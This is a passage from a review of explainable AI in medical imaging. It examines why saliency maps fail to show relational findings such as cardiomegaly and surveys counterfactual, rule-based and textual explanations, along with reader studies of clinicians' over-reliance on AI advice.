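*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) came closer to testing clinical judgment. Six neurosurgeons rated how well their own judgment matched maps from a network that classified gliomas, a type of brain tumor, as lower or high grade from four kinds of MRI image. They wanted the maps to highlight the tumor on the right kind of image. One reported spending 90% of the reading time on contrast-enhanced T1 images, and marked down a map that located the tumor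 well on another kind.

Jin and colleagues turned these preferences into a score. If $s_m$ is the share of the map's value inside the tumor on image type $m$, and $\varphi_m$ is the importance of that type to the model, the score is

$$\text{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m \varphi_m s_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

This measure is much closer than enrichment to what a clinician looks for, because it requires the map to highlight the tumor itself and gives more weight to the images that matter. Even so, the team tested 16 methods and concluded that none produced maps whose plausibility indicated whether the model's decision was good. They used the computed score rather than the neurosurgeons' ratings, so a doctor's impression could still include something the formula leaves out.

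Some evidence suggests that a saliency map can help reveal a wrong prediction. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, radiologists described the areas that a lung cancer model had relied on in screening CT scans. They used the words "solid" and "circumscribed" more often for benign cases that the model had wrongly called malignant than for true cancers. Radiologists may therefore see features in the highlighted areas that help them distinguish false positives from cancers.

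However, the difference was an average over many cases. The radiologists agreed on the main description of only 12% of the areas, so a reader can't rely on these descriptions as a warning sign. The radiologists were also describing the CT scan under the highlighted area, not the map's colors, so a plain circle in the same place might have prompted the same description.

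## Findings that depend on relations between parts of an image

When a model flags a nodule, a radiologist can check the finding by examining the highlighted patch, because a nodule is a local feature. A highlighted patch over the heart isn't enough to check a flag for cardiomegaly, because whether the heart is enlarged depends on its width relative to the chest.

Cardiomegaly is a *relational finding*, one that depends on comparing parts of an image or different images. A saliency map assigns a single number to each location. The map may highlight every region involved in the comparison, but these numbers don't show whether or how the model compared those regions.

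Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, illustrate the problem with a teapot and a vase. Both can have a handle and a spout, so a heatmap may highlight the same parts on each. The position of the spout relative to the handle may be what makes one of them a teapot, but a heatmap cannot express that relation.

### The same heart in two chests

Radiologists often judge heart size on a chest radiograph by the cardiothoracic ratio:

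$$\text{CTR} = \frac{\text{width of the heart}}{\text{greatest inner width of the chest}}$$

A heart is usually considered enlarged if the ratio of its width to the width of the chest is above 0.5. A heart 15.5 cm wide is therefore enlarged in a chest 28 cm wide, where the ratio is 0.55, but not in a chest 33 cm wide, where it is 0.47. A saliency map that highlights the heart is consistent with either finding.

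Models with different rules can also produce the same map. Suppose a network divides the chest into vertical strips half a centimeter wide. The heart fills 31 strips. The narrow chest has 56 strips between its inner walls and the wide chest has 66, and every strip without heart in it is lung. Here are three models, each of which flags cardiomegaly if its score is above zero:

- The **width model** counts the heart strips and subtracts 28, so it flags any heart wider than 14 cm.
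- The **ratio model** counts the heart strips and subtracts half the number of strips in the chest, so it flags exactly the hearts with a ratio above 0.5.
- The **clear-lung model** counts the heart strips, subtracts the number of clear lung strips, and halves the result.

The table gives their scores and the values in their class activation maps.

| Model | Score, 28 cm chest | Score, 33 cm chest | Map value, heart strips | Map value, lung strips |
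|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ratio | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Clear lung | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Grad-CAM removes the negative values, and rescaling makes the heart red whether its value was 1 or 0.5. All three models therefore produce the same heatmap on both films, with only the heart in red, even though the width model wrongly flags the patient with the wide chest.

If the software displayed negative values in blue, the lungs would turn blue for the ratio model but not for the width model. The maps for the ratio model and the clear-lung model would still look the same, because their values are identical while the lungs are clear. But if the patient with the wide chest gets pneumonia and six strips of lung turn white, the clear-lung model's score rises from −2 to 1, and the model flags the heart even though it hasn't changed.

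A high hit rate for cardiomegaly is therefore weak evidence of why the model made its prediction. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, DenseNet-121's maps almost always peaked on the heart in images from the training hospital, yet the model detected only 41% of cardiomegaly cases there and 14% at Stanford, where its threshold was a poor fit.

The map is also too coarse for the comparison. In the 28 cm chest, a heart wider than 14 cm counts as enlarged, so the 15.5 cm heart exceeds the limit by 1.5 cm. That is less than half the width of a cell on DenseNet-121's 10 by 10 grid.

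Clinicians notice when a saliency map doesn't show how parts of an image relate. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021) asked 12 radiology residents about explanations for a cardiomegaly classifier. The published version (Singla 2023) reports that residents called the saliency maps correct but incomplete in 23 of 72 responses. One resident wrote that "thoracic diameter cannot be assessed using highlighted regions of heat map".

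Before they saw any explanation, some residents assumed that the AI had measured the heart against the chest, as they would have done. This assumption could be more harmful than the map's failure to show whether the model made that comparison, because a radiologist who makes it herself may take a heart highlighted in red as a sign that the model did too.

### Kinds of relational findings

The table lists the main kinds of relational findings. The last two are from dermatology.

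| Relation | Example | What a patch leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Enlarged heart | The width of the chest |
| Distance to a landmark | Breathing tube too close to the carina, where the windpipe divides | The distance from the tip to the carina |
| Left-right comparison | Tissue that is denser in one breast than in the same part of the other | The other breast |
| Shift or loss of volume | Collapsed lung that pulls the heart and windpipe toward it | Where the heart and windpipe normally are |
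| Change since an earlier study | Nodule that has grown in a year | The earlier size |
| Absence of a normal structure | Vertebra that has lost a pedicle to a tumor | The missing pedicle |
| Number and distribution | Breast calcifications that follow a duct | The count and the pattern |
| Asymmetry within a lesion | Mole whose halves differ in shape or color | The comparison of the halves |
| Difference from the patient's other lesions | "Ugly duckling" mole | The other moles |

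Sometimes the missing information would change the treatment. If one side of the chest is completely white, a map is likely to highlight that side whether the cause is a large effusion or a collapsed lung. The effusion tends to push the heart and windpipe away, while the collapsed lung pulls them closer. The first patient may need a chest drain, and the second may need a blocked airway cleared. Singla and colleagues note more generally that diseases affecting the same region can have similar maps.

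Whether a breathing tube is placed safely depends on the distance between its tip and the carina. The tip should be roughly 5 cm above the carina when the patient's head is in a neutral position. If it is only 1 cm above, a small movement can push it into one lung's airway and leave the other lung without air. These two positions are 4 cm apart, which is less than the 4.3 cm height of a cell on the 10 by 10 grid, so the patch might be in the same place for both. A "support device" flag doesn't help either, because it only means that a tube is present.

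When a finding depends on left-right comparison, change over time or ugly duckling lesions, the reader should ask which images the model received. A model that analyzes one breast at a time can't have compared it with the other, and a model that receives only today's scan can't detect that a nodule has grown. The map may still look perfect because it neatly highlights the dense tissue or the nodule.

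The ugly duckling sign also depends on comparison, in this case between a mole and the patient's other moles. A dark, irregular mole may be unremarkable on a person with thirty others like it, but alarming on a person whose other moles are small and pale. If a skin classifier receives only a close-up of each patient's mole, and the close-ups look the same, it gives both patients the same score and saliency map.

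Asymmetry within a mole is at least visible in the close-up. But the mole's color, border and asymmetry are all in the same place, so a highlighted patch over the mole could reflect any of them. *GANterfactual*, which describes how to generate alternative medical images as explanations, notes that knowing which areas mattered leaves the user to work out why they mattered. This is especially hard when the relevant difference is in texture rather than location.

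A saliency map cannot highlight a structure that is missing. On a frontal radiograph of the spine, the two pedicles of each vertebra look like a pair of eyes, and a tumor can destroy one pedicle. Covering the gap in an occlusion test hides no pedicle. Covering the remaining pedicle might change the model's score more, and the map would then highlight the healthy side.

Saliency maps are also poorly suited to showing how many findings an image contains. A single lung nodule may be an early cancer that a surgeon can remove, while a dozen nodules suggest that a cancer elsewhere has spread. On a coarse grid, several nodules can share a cell, and interpolation can merge neighboring cells into one patch. If the largest nodule has by far the highest value, rescaling may leave the others almost colorless.

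### How far a map can still help

A map can help with a relational finding by showing the radiologist one of the things she needs to compare. For example, the tip of a breathing tube can be hard to find among wires and other tubes. If the map highlighted the tip, she could find the carina and measure the distance between them herself. A highlighted patch of dense breast tissue could also prompt her to check the other breast.

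A saliency map can help with these findings when the relevant part is hard to find but easy to compare with the rest of the image. Cardiomegaly is the opposite case, because radiologists can easily find the heart and the harder task is judging its size relative to the chest. Even for tubes, the benefit is mostly theoretical so far, because maps in the CheXlocalize benchmark located support devices poorly.

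Another possibility is to assign importance to pairs of regions. Methods based on Shapley values can do this by comparing the effect of two regions together with their separate effects. For regions $i$ and $j$, with everything else removed, the *interaction* is

$$I_{ij} = f(\{i,j\}) - f(\{i\}) - f(\{j\}) + f(\varnothing)$$

where $f$ is the model's output when only the listed regions are present. For the function in the first section that returns the smaller of its two inputs, 1 and 3, the output is 1 with both inputs and 0 if either is missing. The interaction is therefore 1, which correctly shows that the result depends on having both.

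However, measuring pairwise interactions can miss a comparison between two parts of an image. In the 28 cm chest, the ratio model's score is 3 with both heart and lungs present, 15.5 with the heart alone, −12.5 with the lungs alone, and 0 with neither. The interaction is 3 − 15.5 + 12.5 + 0, which is zero. The model uses exactly the rule that a radiologist would want, but it compares the two widths by subtraction, so the pairwise method detects no relation. If we explained the probability $\sigma(z)$ instead of the score $z$, the interaction would not be zero, even though the model's rule would be the same.

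A nonzero interaction also doesn't show which relation the model used. It might show that the model's output depends jointly on the tube tip and the carina, but not whether the model classifies a distance of 2 cm between them as too close.

There are also far too many pairs to display. Fifty superpixels make 1,225 pairs, and the 100 cells of a 10 by 10 grid make 4,950. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (2019) deals with this by using LIME's weights to select superpixels that might be relevant, then describing the spatial relations between them. But this selection might discard a region that matters only in combination with another, because such a region can have a LIME weight near zero.

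### Measurements drawn on the image

The simplest way to show a relation is to measure it. For cardiomegaly, software can draw one line across the heart and another across the chest, and print both lengths and their ratio. Singla and colleagues used a network to outline the heart and lungs, then calculated the ratio from the outlines. They measured the heart between its leftmost and rightmost points, and the chest between the widest points of the lungs.

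A radiologist can check this kind of display by eye. Suppose a normal heart is 13.5 cm wide in a 28 cm chest, but the software places one end of the line 1 cm outside the heart. The ratio rises from 0.48 to 0.52, so the software reports an enlarged heart. The radiologist can see that the line is too long and correct it. She could not correct the same error from a saliency map, because the map would not show the line.

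She also needs to know how the technologist took the film. The 0.5 cutoff is meant for films on which the X-ray beam enters through the patient's back. On most bedside films it enters through the front, which magnifies the heart. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the beam entered through the front on 84% of the Stanford films with a recorded beam direction, compared with 38% of those from the NIH. A display that printed the ratio without the beam direction would make some normal hearts on these front-entry films appear enlarged.

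The same approach works for other distances. Software could mark the tube tip and the carina and print the distance between them, or mark a nodule's diameter on this year's scan and last year's.

A measurement doesn't explain why a separate classifier flagged an image. If the classifier flags cardiomegaly and the measured ratio is 0.47, the radiologist knows only that the two results conflict. That may be enough for her to make a decision about the heart, because she can check the measurement and ignore the classifier. An auditor who wants to know what the classifier relied on needs a different method.

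### Counterfactual images

A *counterfactual image* is a version of the patient's image altered so that the model would give a different result. It can show a relation between parts because it includes the whole image. If the heart grows from one frame to the next while the chest stays the same, the viewer sees the ratio change. Researchers have used such images to audit skin classifiers and chest radiograph models.

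Singla and colleagues trained a generative network that takes a radiograph $x$ and a desired score $c$ between 0 and 1. It produces a new image $x_c$ that meets three conditions:

1. It looks like a real radiograph.
2. The classifier $f$ gives it a score close to the desired one, so $f(x_c) \approx c$.
3. If $c$ is the score that the original already had, the network returns the original, with the anatomy and any devices intact.

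Raising $c$ in steps gives a series of images, from a normal heart to an enlarged one, that the viewer can play as a video. Subtracting the first image from the last gives a map of what changed, but this map has the same limits as any other saliency map.

The classifier was a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest radiographs. Singla and colleagues counted a counterfactual as valid if it moved the classifier's score by more than 0.8. This happened for 91% of images for cardiomegaly, 97% for effusion and 98% for edema. With CycleGAN, which transforms images without using the classifier, the figures were 43%, 49% and 57%.

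The team then measured the cardiothoracic ratio before and after each change. The ratio rose on average when the network turned a negative film into a positive one, and fell when it did the reverse. Both differences were highly significant. The team concluded that the classifier uses clinically relevant information.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the classifier uses the ratio, because the width model would pass the same test. To raise the width model's score, the generative network would have to widen the heart, which also raises the ratio if the chest stays the same size.

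A test that changes only the chest would be more informative. Widening the chest from 28 to 33 cm would lower the ratio model's score from 3 to −2 but leave the width model's score at 3. *DBCE* (2023) describes a method that might be adapted for this. It smoothly deforms the image until the model's prediction changes, producing counterfactuals that differ from the original in shape and position.

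Counterfactuals can also mislead because many different changes to an image can produce the same prediction (Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues, 2022, *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*). The search for a counterfactual may therefore alter features that have nothing to do with the disease, particularly if the model's scores are poorly calibrated. In 17 responses to Singla and colleagues' videos, residents noted changes in density, brightness or other features unrelated to heart size. These changes could reflect a shortcut in the classifier or be side effects of the generative network.

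Small objects also tend to disappear from counterfactual images. When Singla and colleagues generated counterfactuals from images that showed a pacemaker, an automatic detector still found the pacemaker in only 52% of them, although it may have missed some that were there. A counterfactual about the position of a breathing tube would be useless if the tube disappeared.

The evidence from readers is mixed. The 12 residents each saw six films and rated from 1 to 5 whether they understood how the AI had reached its assessment. The average rating was 3.14 without an explanation, 3.31 with a saliency map and 3.72 with the counterfactual video. Only the difference between the video and no explanation was statistically significant. That result is less certain than it appears because the analysis treated the 72 ratings as independent, although each resident contributed six. The residents chose the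 video as the most helpful explanation in 57% of responses, but people can feel that they understand a model and still misjudge its predictions.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) came closer to testing judgment. Two radiologists assessed 240 predictions, half of them false positives, and rated how confident they were that each was correct. They saw each prediction once with ordinary saliency maps and once with an animated counterfactual. The counterfactuals made them more confident in true positives but had no significant effect on their confidence in false positives. Counterfactuals could therefore make radiologists less likely to dismiss a correct prediction, but wouldn't help them reject a wrong one. The counterfactual display also included a heatmap of the changes, so the animation may not account for the whole effect.

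### Rules learned over parts

Some methods state the relation as a rule. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021) describes the basic procedure. Software finds the parts of the image that the network has learned to recognize, names them, and records how they are arranged. It then uses inductive logic programming (ILP) to search for logical rules that fit the positive examples but not the negative ones. A resulting rule might be "a teapot has a spout to the right of its handle".

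Finzel and colleagues' method, CoReX, finds the parts by tracing how much each filter in the last convolutional layer contributed to the output. A person can name a part by looking at the images in which its filter mattered most. To check whether a part matters, the method masks it and measures how well the network still performs. Finzel and colleagues report that the rules reproduced the network's predictions well on several datasets. In a study whose participants included experts, rules combined with pictures were more useful for assessing the network than either alone.

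A rule learner can only find relations that its vocabulary includes. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* is limited to spatial relations between parts. A learner given only "left of" and "above" could not discover that a heart is wider than half the chest. In *A New Approach for Explainable Multiple Organ Annotation with Few Data* (2019), an expert chooses the relations in advance. The software then learns which of them best identify each organ, and uses those to label the organs and explain the labels. For cardiomegaly, the expert would need to include relative width.

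The rule can also predict the network's output accurately and still be wrong about how the network works. Suppose the width model and the ratio model agree on 950 of 1,000 films because most patients have chests of similar width. The rule "the heart is wider than half the chest" would then match the width model's output on 95% of films, although the width model never measures the chest. The 50 films on which the models disagree would show whether a network uses the width or the ratio, so a vendor should report how the rule performs on patients with unusually narrow or wide chests.

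Rules have the advantage that a doctor can correct them. *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine* (Schmid and Finzel, 2020) proposes that the doctor and the system explain their decisions to each other. *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid, 2020) describes this as a dialog in which experts contribute their knowledge step by step. A radiologist who saw the rule "the heart is wider than 14 cm" could point out that it ignores the width of the chest, but she could not detect this error from a saliency map that only marked the heart in red.

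### Earlier images and written explanations

To help the radiologist judge a change over time, the display should show the earlier and current scans side by side, with the same nodule marked on each and its size printed beside it. She can then check that the software has matched the right nodules and measured them in the same way. Two saliency maps side by side wouldn't be enough, because a larger patch could reflect a larger nodule, a higher score or a different display setting.

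Words can express any of these relations, including those that are hard to draw. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) tests which phrases matter most in changing a model's output from "no finding" to a given disease. For cardiomegaly, the top phrases included "increased cardiac diameter" and "increased cardiothoracic ratio". These phrases are much closer to a radiologist's reasoning than a red patch is. But the first describes a model that uses heart width, and the second describes one that uses the ratio of heart width to chest width, so the result still doesn't show which rule the classifier follows. Both phrases probably apply to many of the same patients, which would make them hard to separate.

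Written explanations from vision-language models have a more basic problem. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that they may be plausible without being faithful. A model could write that the heart is more than half as wide as the chest without having compared the two, because radiology reports often contain such sentences. Whether a physician can check an explanation depends partly on what it contains. "The heart is enlarged" only repeats the flag, but a radiologist can confirm or refute "The heart is 15.5 cm wide and the chest is 28 cm wide" with two measurements, even if the model reached its answer another way.

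## How radiologists and other physicians respond to maps

A radiologist who sees a red patch over a suspected nodule can examine that area and judge for herself, or she can take the patch as a reason to agree with the model. To find out which happens, researchers show physicians AI advice that is sometimes wrong, vary the markings on the image, and count the correct diagnoses.

A mark could affect the reader in two ways. It shortens her search by directing her to one place instead of the whole film. It also makes her more likely to agree, because many places on a chest radiograph resemble a finding once somebody has pointed to them. Both effects help when the advice is right. When it is wrong, she focuses on the wrong place, and two crossing ribs can start to look like a nodule.

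The balance depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a mark raises readers' accuracy by $a$ percentage points when the advice is right and lowers it by $b$ points when the advice is wrong. If a share $p$ of the advice is right, the overall change is

$$\Delta = pa - (1-p)b$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $b/(a+b)$. In most experiments the researchers choose $p$, so a result averaged over right and wrong advice is a poor guide to results in a hospital where the model is right more or less often.

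### Boxes compared with example images

In 2022, a team from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland tested 220 physicians in the United States. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most (166) were residents.

Each physician read eight chest radiographs. They looked at each film first and then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI system as accurate as an expert. The advice was right for six films and wrong for two. The team randomly assigned each physician to see one of two kinds of explanation. One was a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other was a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, shown beside the patient's film with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

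| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Box | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 19.0 s |
| Right | Example image | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 22.7 s |
| Wrong | Box | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 19.6 s |
| Wrong | Example image | 62 of 238 (26.1%) | 23.5 s |

When the advice was right, physicians were significantly more accurate with boxes. The gap was widest for a rib fracture (64% with boxes against 46% with the other explanation) and a hiatus hernia (97% against 80%), in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm. For one of the two pneumothoraces, accuracy was 97% with either explanation. This is consistent with boxes helping mainly with findings that are easy to overlook, but each of these three comparisons comes from a single film.

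When the advice was wrong, the boxes made no significant difference to accuracy, but the team warns that the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Only a quarter of the readings involved wrong advice. If we treat those readings as independent, the results are compatible with any effect from an 11-point drop in accuracy to a 6-point rise.

That range matters because it changes how often the advice must be right for boxes to beat example images. If boxes gain 7.5 points when the advice is right and lose 2.5 when it is wrong, more than a quarter of the advice must be right. If they lose 11 points, about 60% must be right. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, at most 53% of the flags at any hospital were correct.

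The team also calculated *simple trust*, their term for how far the physician's final diagnosis agreed with or departed from the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering the advice. Quick agreement gives a high positive value. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with example images, whether the advice was right or wrong. The team describes simple trust as "reliance without verification" and warns that boxes could increase over-reliance.

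The warning is reasonable, but the measure can't show that anyone skipped a check. A physician who agrees completely scores 5.3% per second after 19 seconds but 4.3% after 23. Physicians probably understand a box faster than a second radiograph, so the box would score higher even if they checked both equally carefully.

Unexpectedly, the results depended on both the physician's expertise and the AI's displayed confidence, which ranged from 65% to 94%. When the advice was right, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes only if the confidence was at least 80%. Radiologists did better with boxes only if it was below 80%. The team suggests that boxes shown with high confidence sway non-experts, while experts distrust example images when the AI's confidence is low. However, the researchers had also made the boxes tighter and the example images more typical when the confidence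 was high, so these differences could explain the pattern as well as the displayed percentages could.

The experiment has two larger limits. Radiologists drew the boxes to imitate an accurate system, so the results are closer to the best case for a mark than to what a saliency map would achieve. Also, no group received the advice without an explanation, so boxes may have made physicians more accurate, or example images may have made them less so. The physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was do not help distinguish these possibilities, because they did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

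### Wrong results with and without a box

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) did include advice without a mark. They also studied the decision used as an example in the first section, whether to order a CT scan for a possible nodule.

Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each film was labeled "normal" or "abnormal", and the radiologists believed the labels came from an AI program. A thoracic radiologist on the study team had chosen the labels and made twelve of them wrong, marking eight films without a nodule as "abnormal" and four with cancer as "normal".

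In some sessions, the team told the radiologists that the AI result would be kept in the patient's record, and in another that it would not. In the last session, a box marked the suspicious region on every film with an "abnormal" AI result. One radiologist had partly guessed the study's purpose, so the analysis covers the other five. The table shows their errors on the twelve films with wrong AI results.

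| Session | Cancers not followed up | Unnecessary CT scans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

A single wrong word made experienced radiologists miss cancers they had almost always caught without it. The box had a small effect by comparison.

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that a box reduces the harm of wrong results, but their evidence for this is weak. The rate of missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session with boxes, but the four films involved never had a box because the AI had supposedly found them normal. The team suggests that boxes on other films saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the films without one. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists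 were reading the same films for the fourth time.

The eight false alarms did have boxes. For these films, the rate of unnecessary scans fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, which was not statistically significant. Five radiologists read eight films each, giving only 40 readings per session, so the difference is about two readings. If boxes strongly encouraged radiologists to agree, we would expect more unnecessary scans with them. But an experiment this small can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

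The benefit is clearer when the AI was right. Radiologists followed up significantly more of the cancers it correctly identified when they saw a box than when they didn't, although practice may also have contributed to this difference.

### Maps that reveal a biased model

People hope saliency maps will expose a model that relies on the wrong features. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, none of whom were radiologists.

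The clinicians read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with laboratory results and a chest radiograph. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The Hospitalist reports that the outcome was correct diagnoses as a share of all assessments. The clinicians first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the team had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

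Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with explanations. The explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They could have more than halved the loss or made it slightly worse, but they almost certainly did not eliminate it.

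The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An auditor would have found these obviously implausible maps useful. But to benefit from one, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted patch was on bone, realize that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, and reject the model's advice.

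A radiologist might do this more readily than a hospital physician, since she knows what each part of the film can and can't show. The clinicians also saw only three biased predictions each. An auditor with 200 maps would see the same irrelevant bone highlighted repeatedly, but a clinician who sees three odd patches can easily dismiss them as a quirk of the software.

### Heatmaps on brain scans and limb radiographs

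Maps have also added little to correct advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% after seeing the AI's prediction, and 88.5% after also seeing a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The map always came after the prediction, so it could only help with what the prediction had left unresolved.

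Two British-led experiments involved radiographers, who take the images. In the United Kingdom, some radiographers train further as reporting radiographers and write diagnoses. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 of them to each read 18 examinations of the arm, shoulder or hand. They gave their own diagnosis, then saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, and finally the AI's classification of "pathology" or "no pathology".

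The radiographers agreed with the AI's verdict on 26 of the 30 examinations in the study. But when they had marked an abnormality on an image, the heatmap often highlighted a different place. In 144 such judgments, they fully agreed with the map in 32, partially agreed in 46 and did not agree at all in 66.

The specialists also tended to trust the AI less when they disagreed with its heatmap. Trust had a rank correlation of 0.58 with agreement on the heatmap and 0.37 with agreement on the verdict. Yet they said the AI would change their minds about a diagnosis in only 2 of 216 responses, and that it might in another 35. Rainey and colleagues had no independent diagnoses and used the radiographers' own consensus as the truth, so it is unclear how often the radiographers were right to keep their diagnoses.

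Less experienced readers reported changing their minds more often. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, repeated the sequence with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who each read three of 21 examinations. The AI was right on only 12. After seeing a heatmap, students said they had changed their mind 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. The table shows accuracy at each stage for two overlapping groups of examinations.

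| Readers and examinations | No AI | After heatmap | After AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, pathology present | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Qualified, pathology present | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

On examinations with pathology, the heatmap made readers significantly less accurate. When the AI was right, the heatmap made no difference across both groups, and accuracy improved only after the verdict.

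Part of the reason may be that a heatmap shown without the model's prediction is hard to interpret, since even a normal image's map has a strongest point. A student who sees a wrist fracture and then a highlighted patch over the elbow doesn't know whether the model has detected something at the elbow or nothing anywhere, and she may begin to doubt the fracture.

The experiment can't establish this. Only nine examinations showed pathology, and about 85% of the participants used a phone or a home computer. The readers also judged single images before and after seeing the heatmap, but whole examinations after seeing the verdict. A fracture may be visible in only one view, so part of the final rise in accuracy could come from having more views.

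### Written explanations

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 films with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and answered whether it was definitely, maybe or not present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Twenty films came with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. A network trained on radiology reports wrote the explanations, so they resembled a radiologist's own sentences.

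Averaged over all films, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with maps, and 7.3 points less accurate with text than with both. Text thus caused more over-reliance than maps did. Participants didn't notice this, and ranked text as the best explanation and maps as the worst, below no explanation. They also thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although all four versions were equally accurate.

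Three radiologists in Kayser and colleagues' study rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was clinically correct. These ratings don't measure faithfulness. An explanation could help when it was good and the suggestion was right, or when it was poor and the suggestion was wrong, in which case a bad map worked as a warning.

In the other two situations, maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. A poor map could lead participants to reject a correct suggestion, and a good map could lead them to accept a wrong one. Where maps helped, they helped most when combined with text. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with the suggestion alone and 4.5 points higher than with maps alone, so maps alone were only about 2 points better than no explanation.

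These results are harder to use because a map's rating partly reflects whether the suggestion was right. A map for a collapsed lung can hardly be clinically correct if the lung isn't collapsed, and the researchers report that the ratings were strongly related to whether the suggestions were correct. A physician reading the film has no such rating and must work out from the image whether the map is a sign that the suggestion is wrong.

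Text had a better result in an experiment that used no maps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each of 101 American radiologists 20 published CT or MRI cases to diagnose in their own words. A control group had no AI. The other three groups saw output from GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

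Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group. The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not significant. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize GPT-4's mistakes.

Their figures only partly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, step-by-step reasoning was much safer than the list but no safer than the single diagnosis. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with reasoning, 63% to 80% of the time with the list (depending on whether the explanation was correct), and 25% to 31% of the time with the single diagnosis.

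GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). The advantage of the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared when the team considered only cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though that left fewer cases in which the format could matter.

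The two text experiments seem to conflict because they used different explanations and different readers. The explanations in *Fool Me Once?* were short statements about what the film showed, and the readers were not radiologists. They could easily accept a fluent sentence about an opacity they weren't sure they could see. GPT-4's reasoning ran to almost 200 words and gave specialists several steps to check against what they already knew.

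### When a mark leads to over-reliance

Much of the over-reliance in these experiments occurred without any mark on the image. The word "normal" alone led radiologists to miss cancers, and the biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy even without an explanation. A mark seems to increase over-reliance mainly when the marked region appears to support the wrong advice, as when two crossing ribs look like a nodule.

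Such marks are probably common in practice, since in Chapagai and colleagues' study the maps for DenseNet-121's wrong flags were usually about as concentrated on the chest as the maps for its correct ones. But in the two experiments with boxes on chest radiographs, people had placed the boxes, and the experiments with real heatmaps tested people in other professions. It is therefore uncertain how often radiologists would accept a real model's false flag because of its map.

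Map quality explains much of the contrast between boxes and heatmaps. The boxes that radiologists drew led readers to the finding, but the heatmaps in the 2024 radiographer study didn't overlap the abnormality the reader had marked almost half of the time. Such a map can't shorten the search, and a reader who trusts it may look in the wrong place. Companies therefore shouldn't use the 7.5-point advantage of boxes over example images to market a product that uses Grad-CAM.

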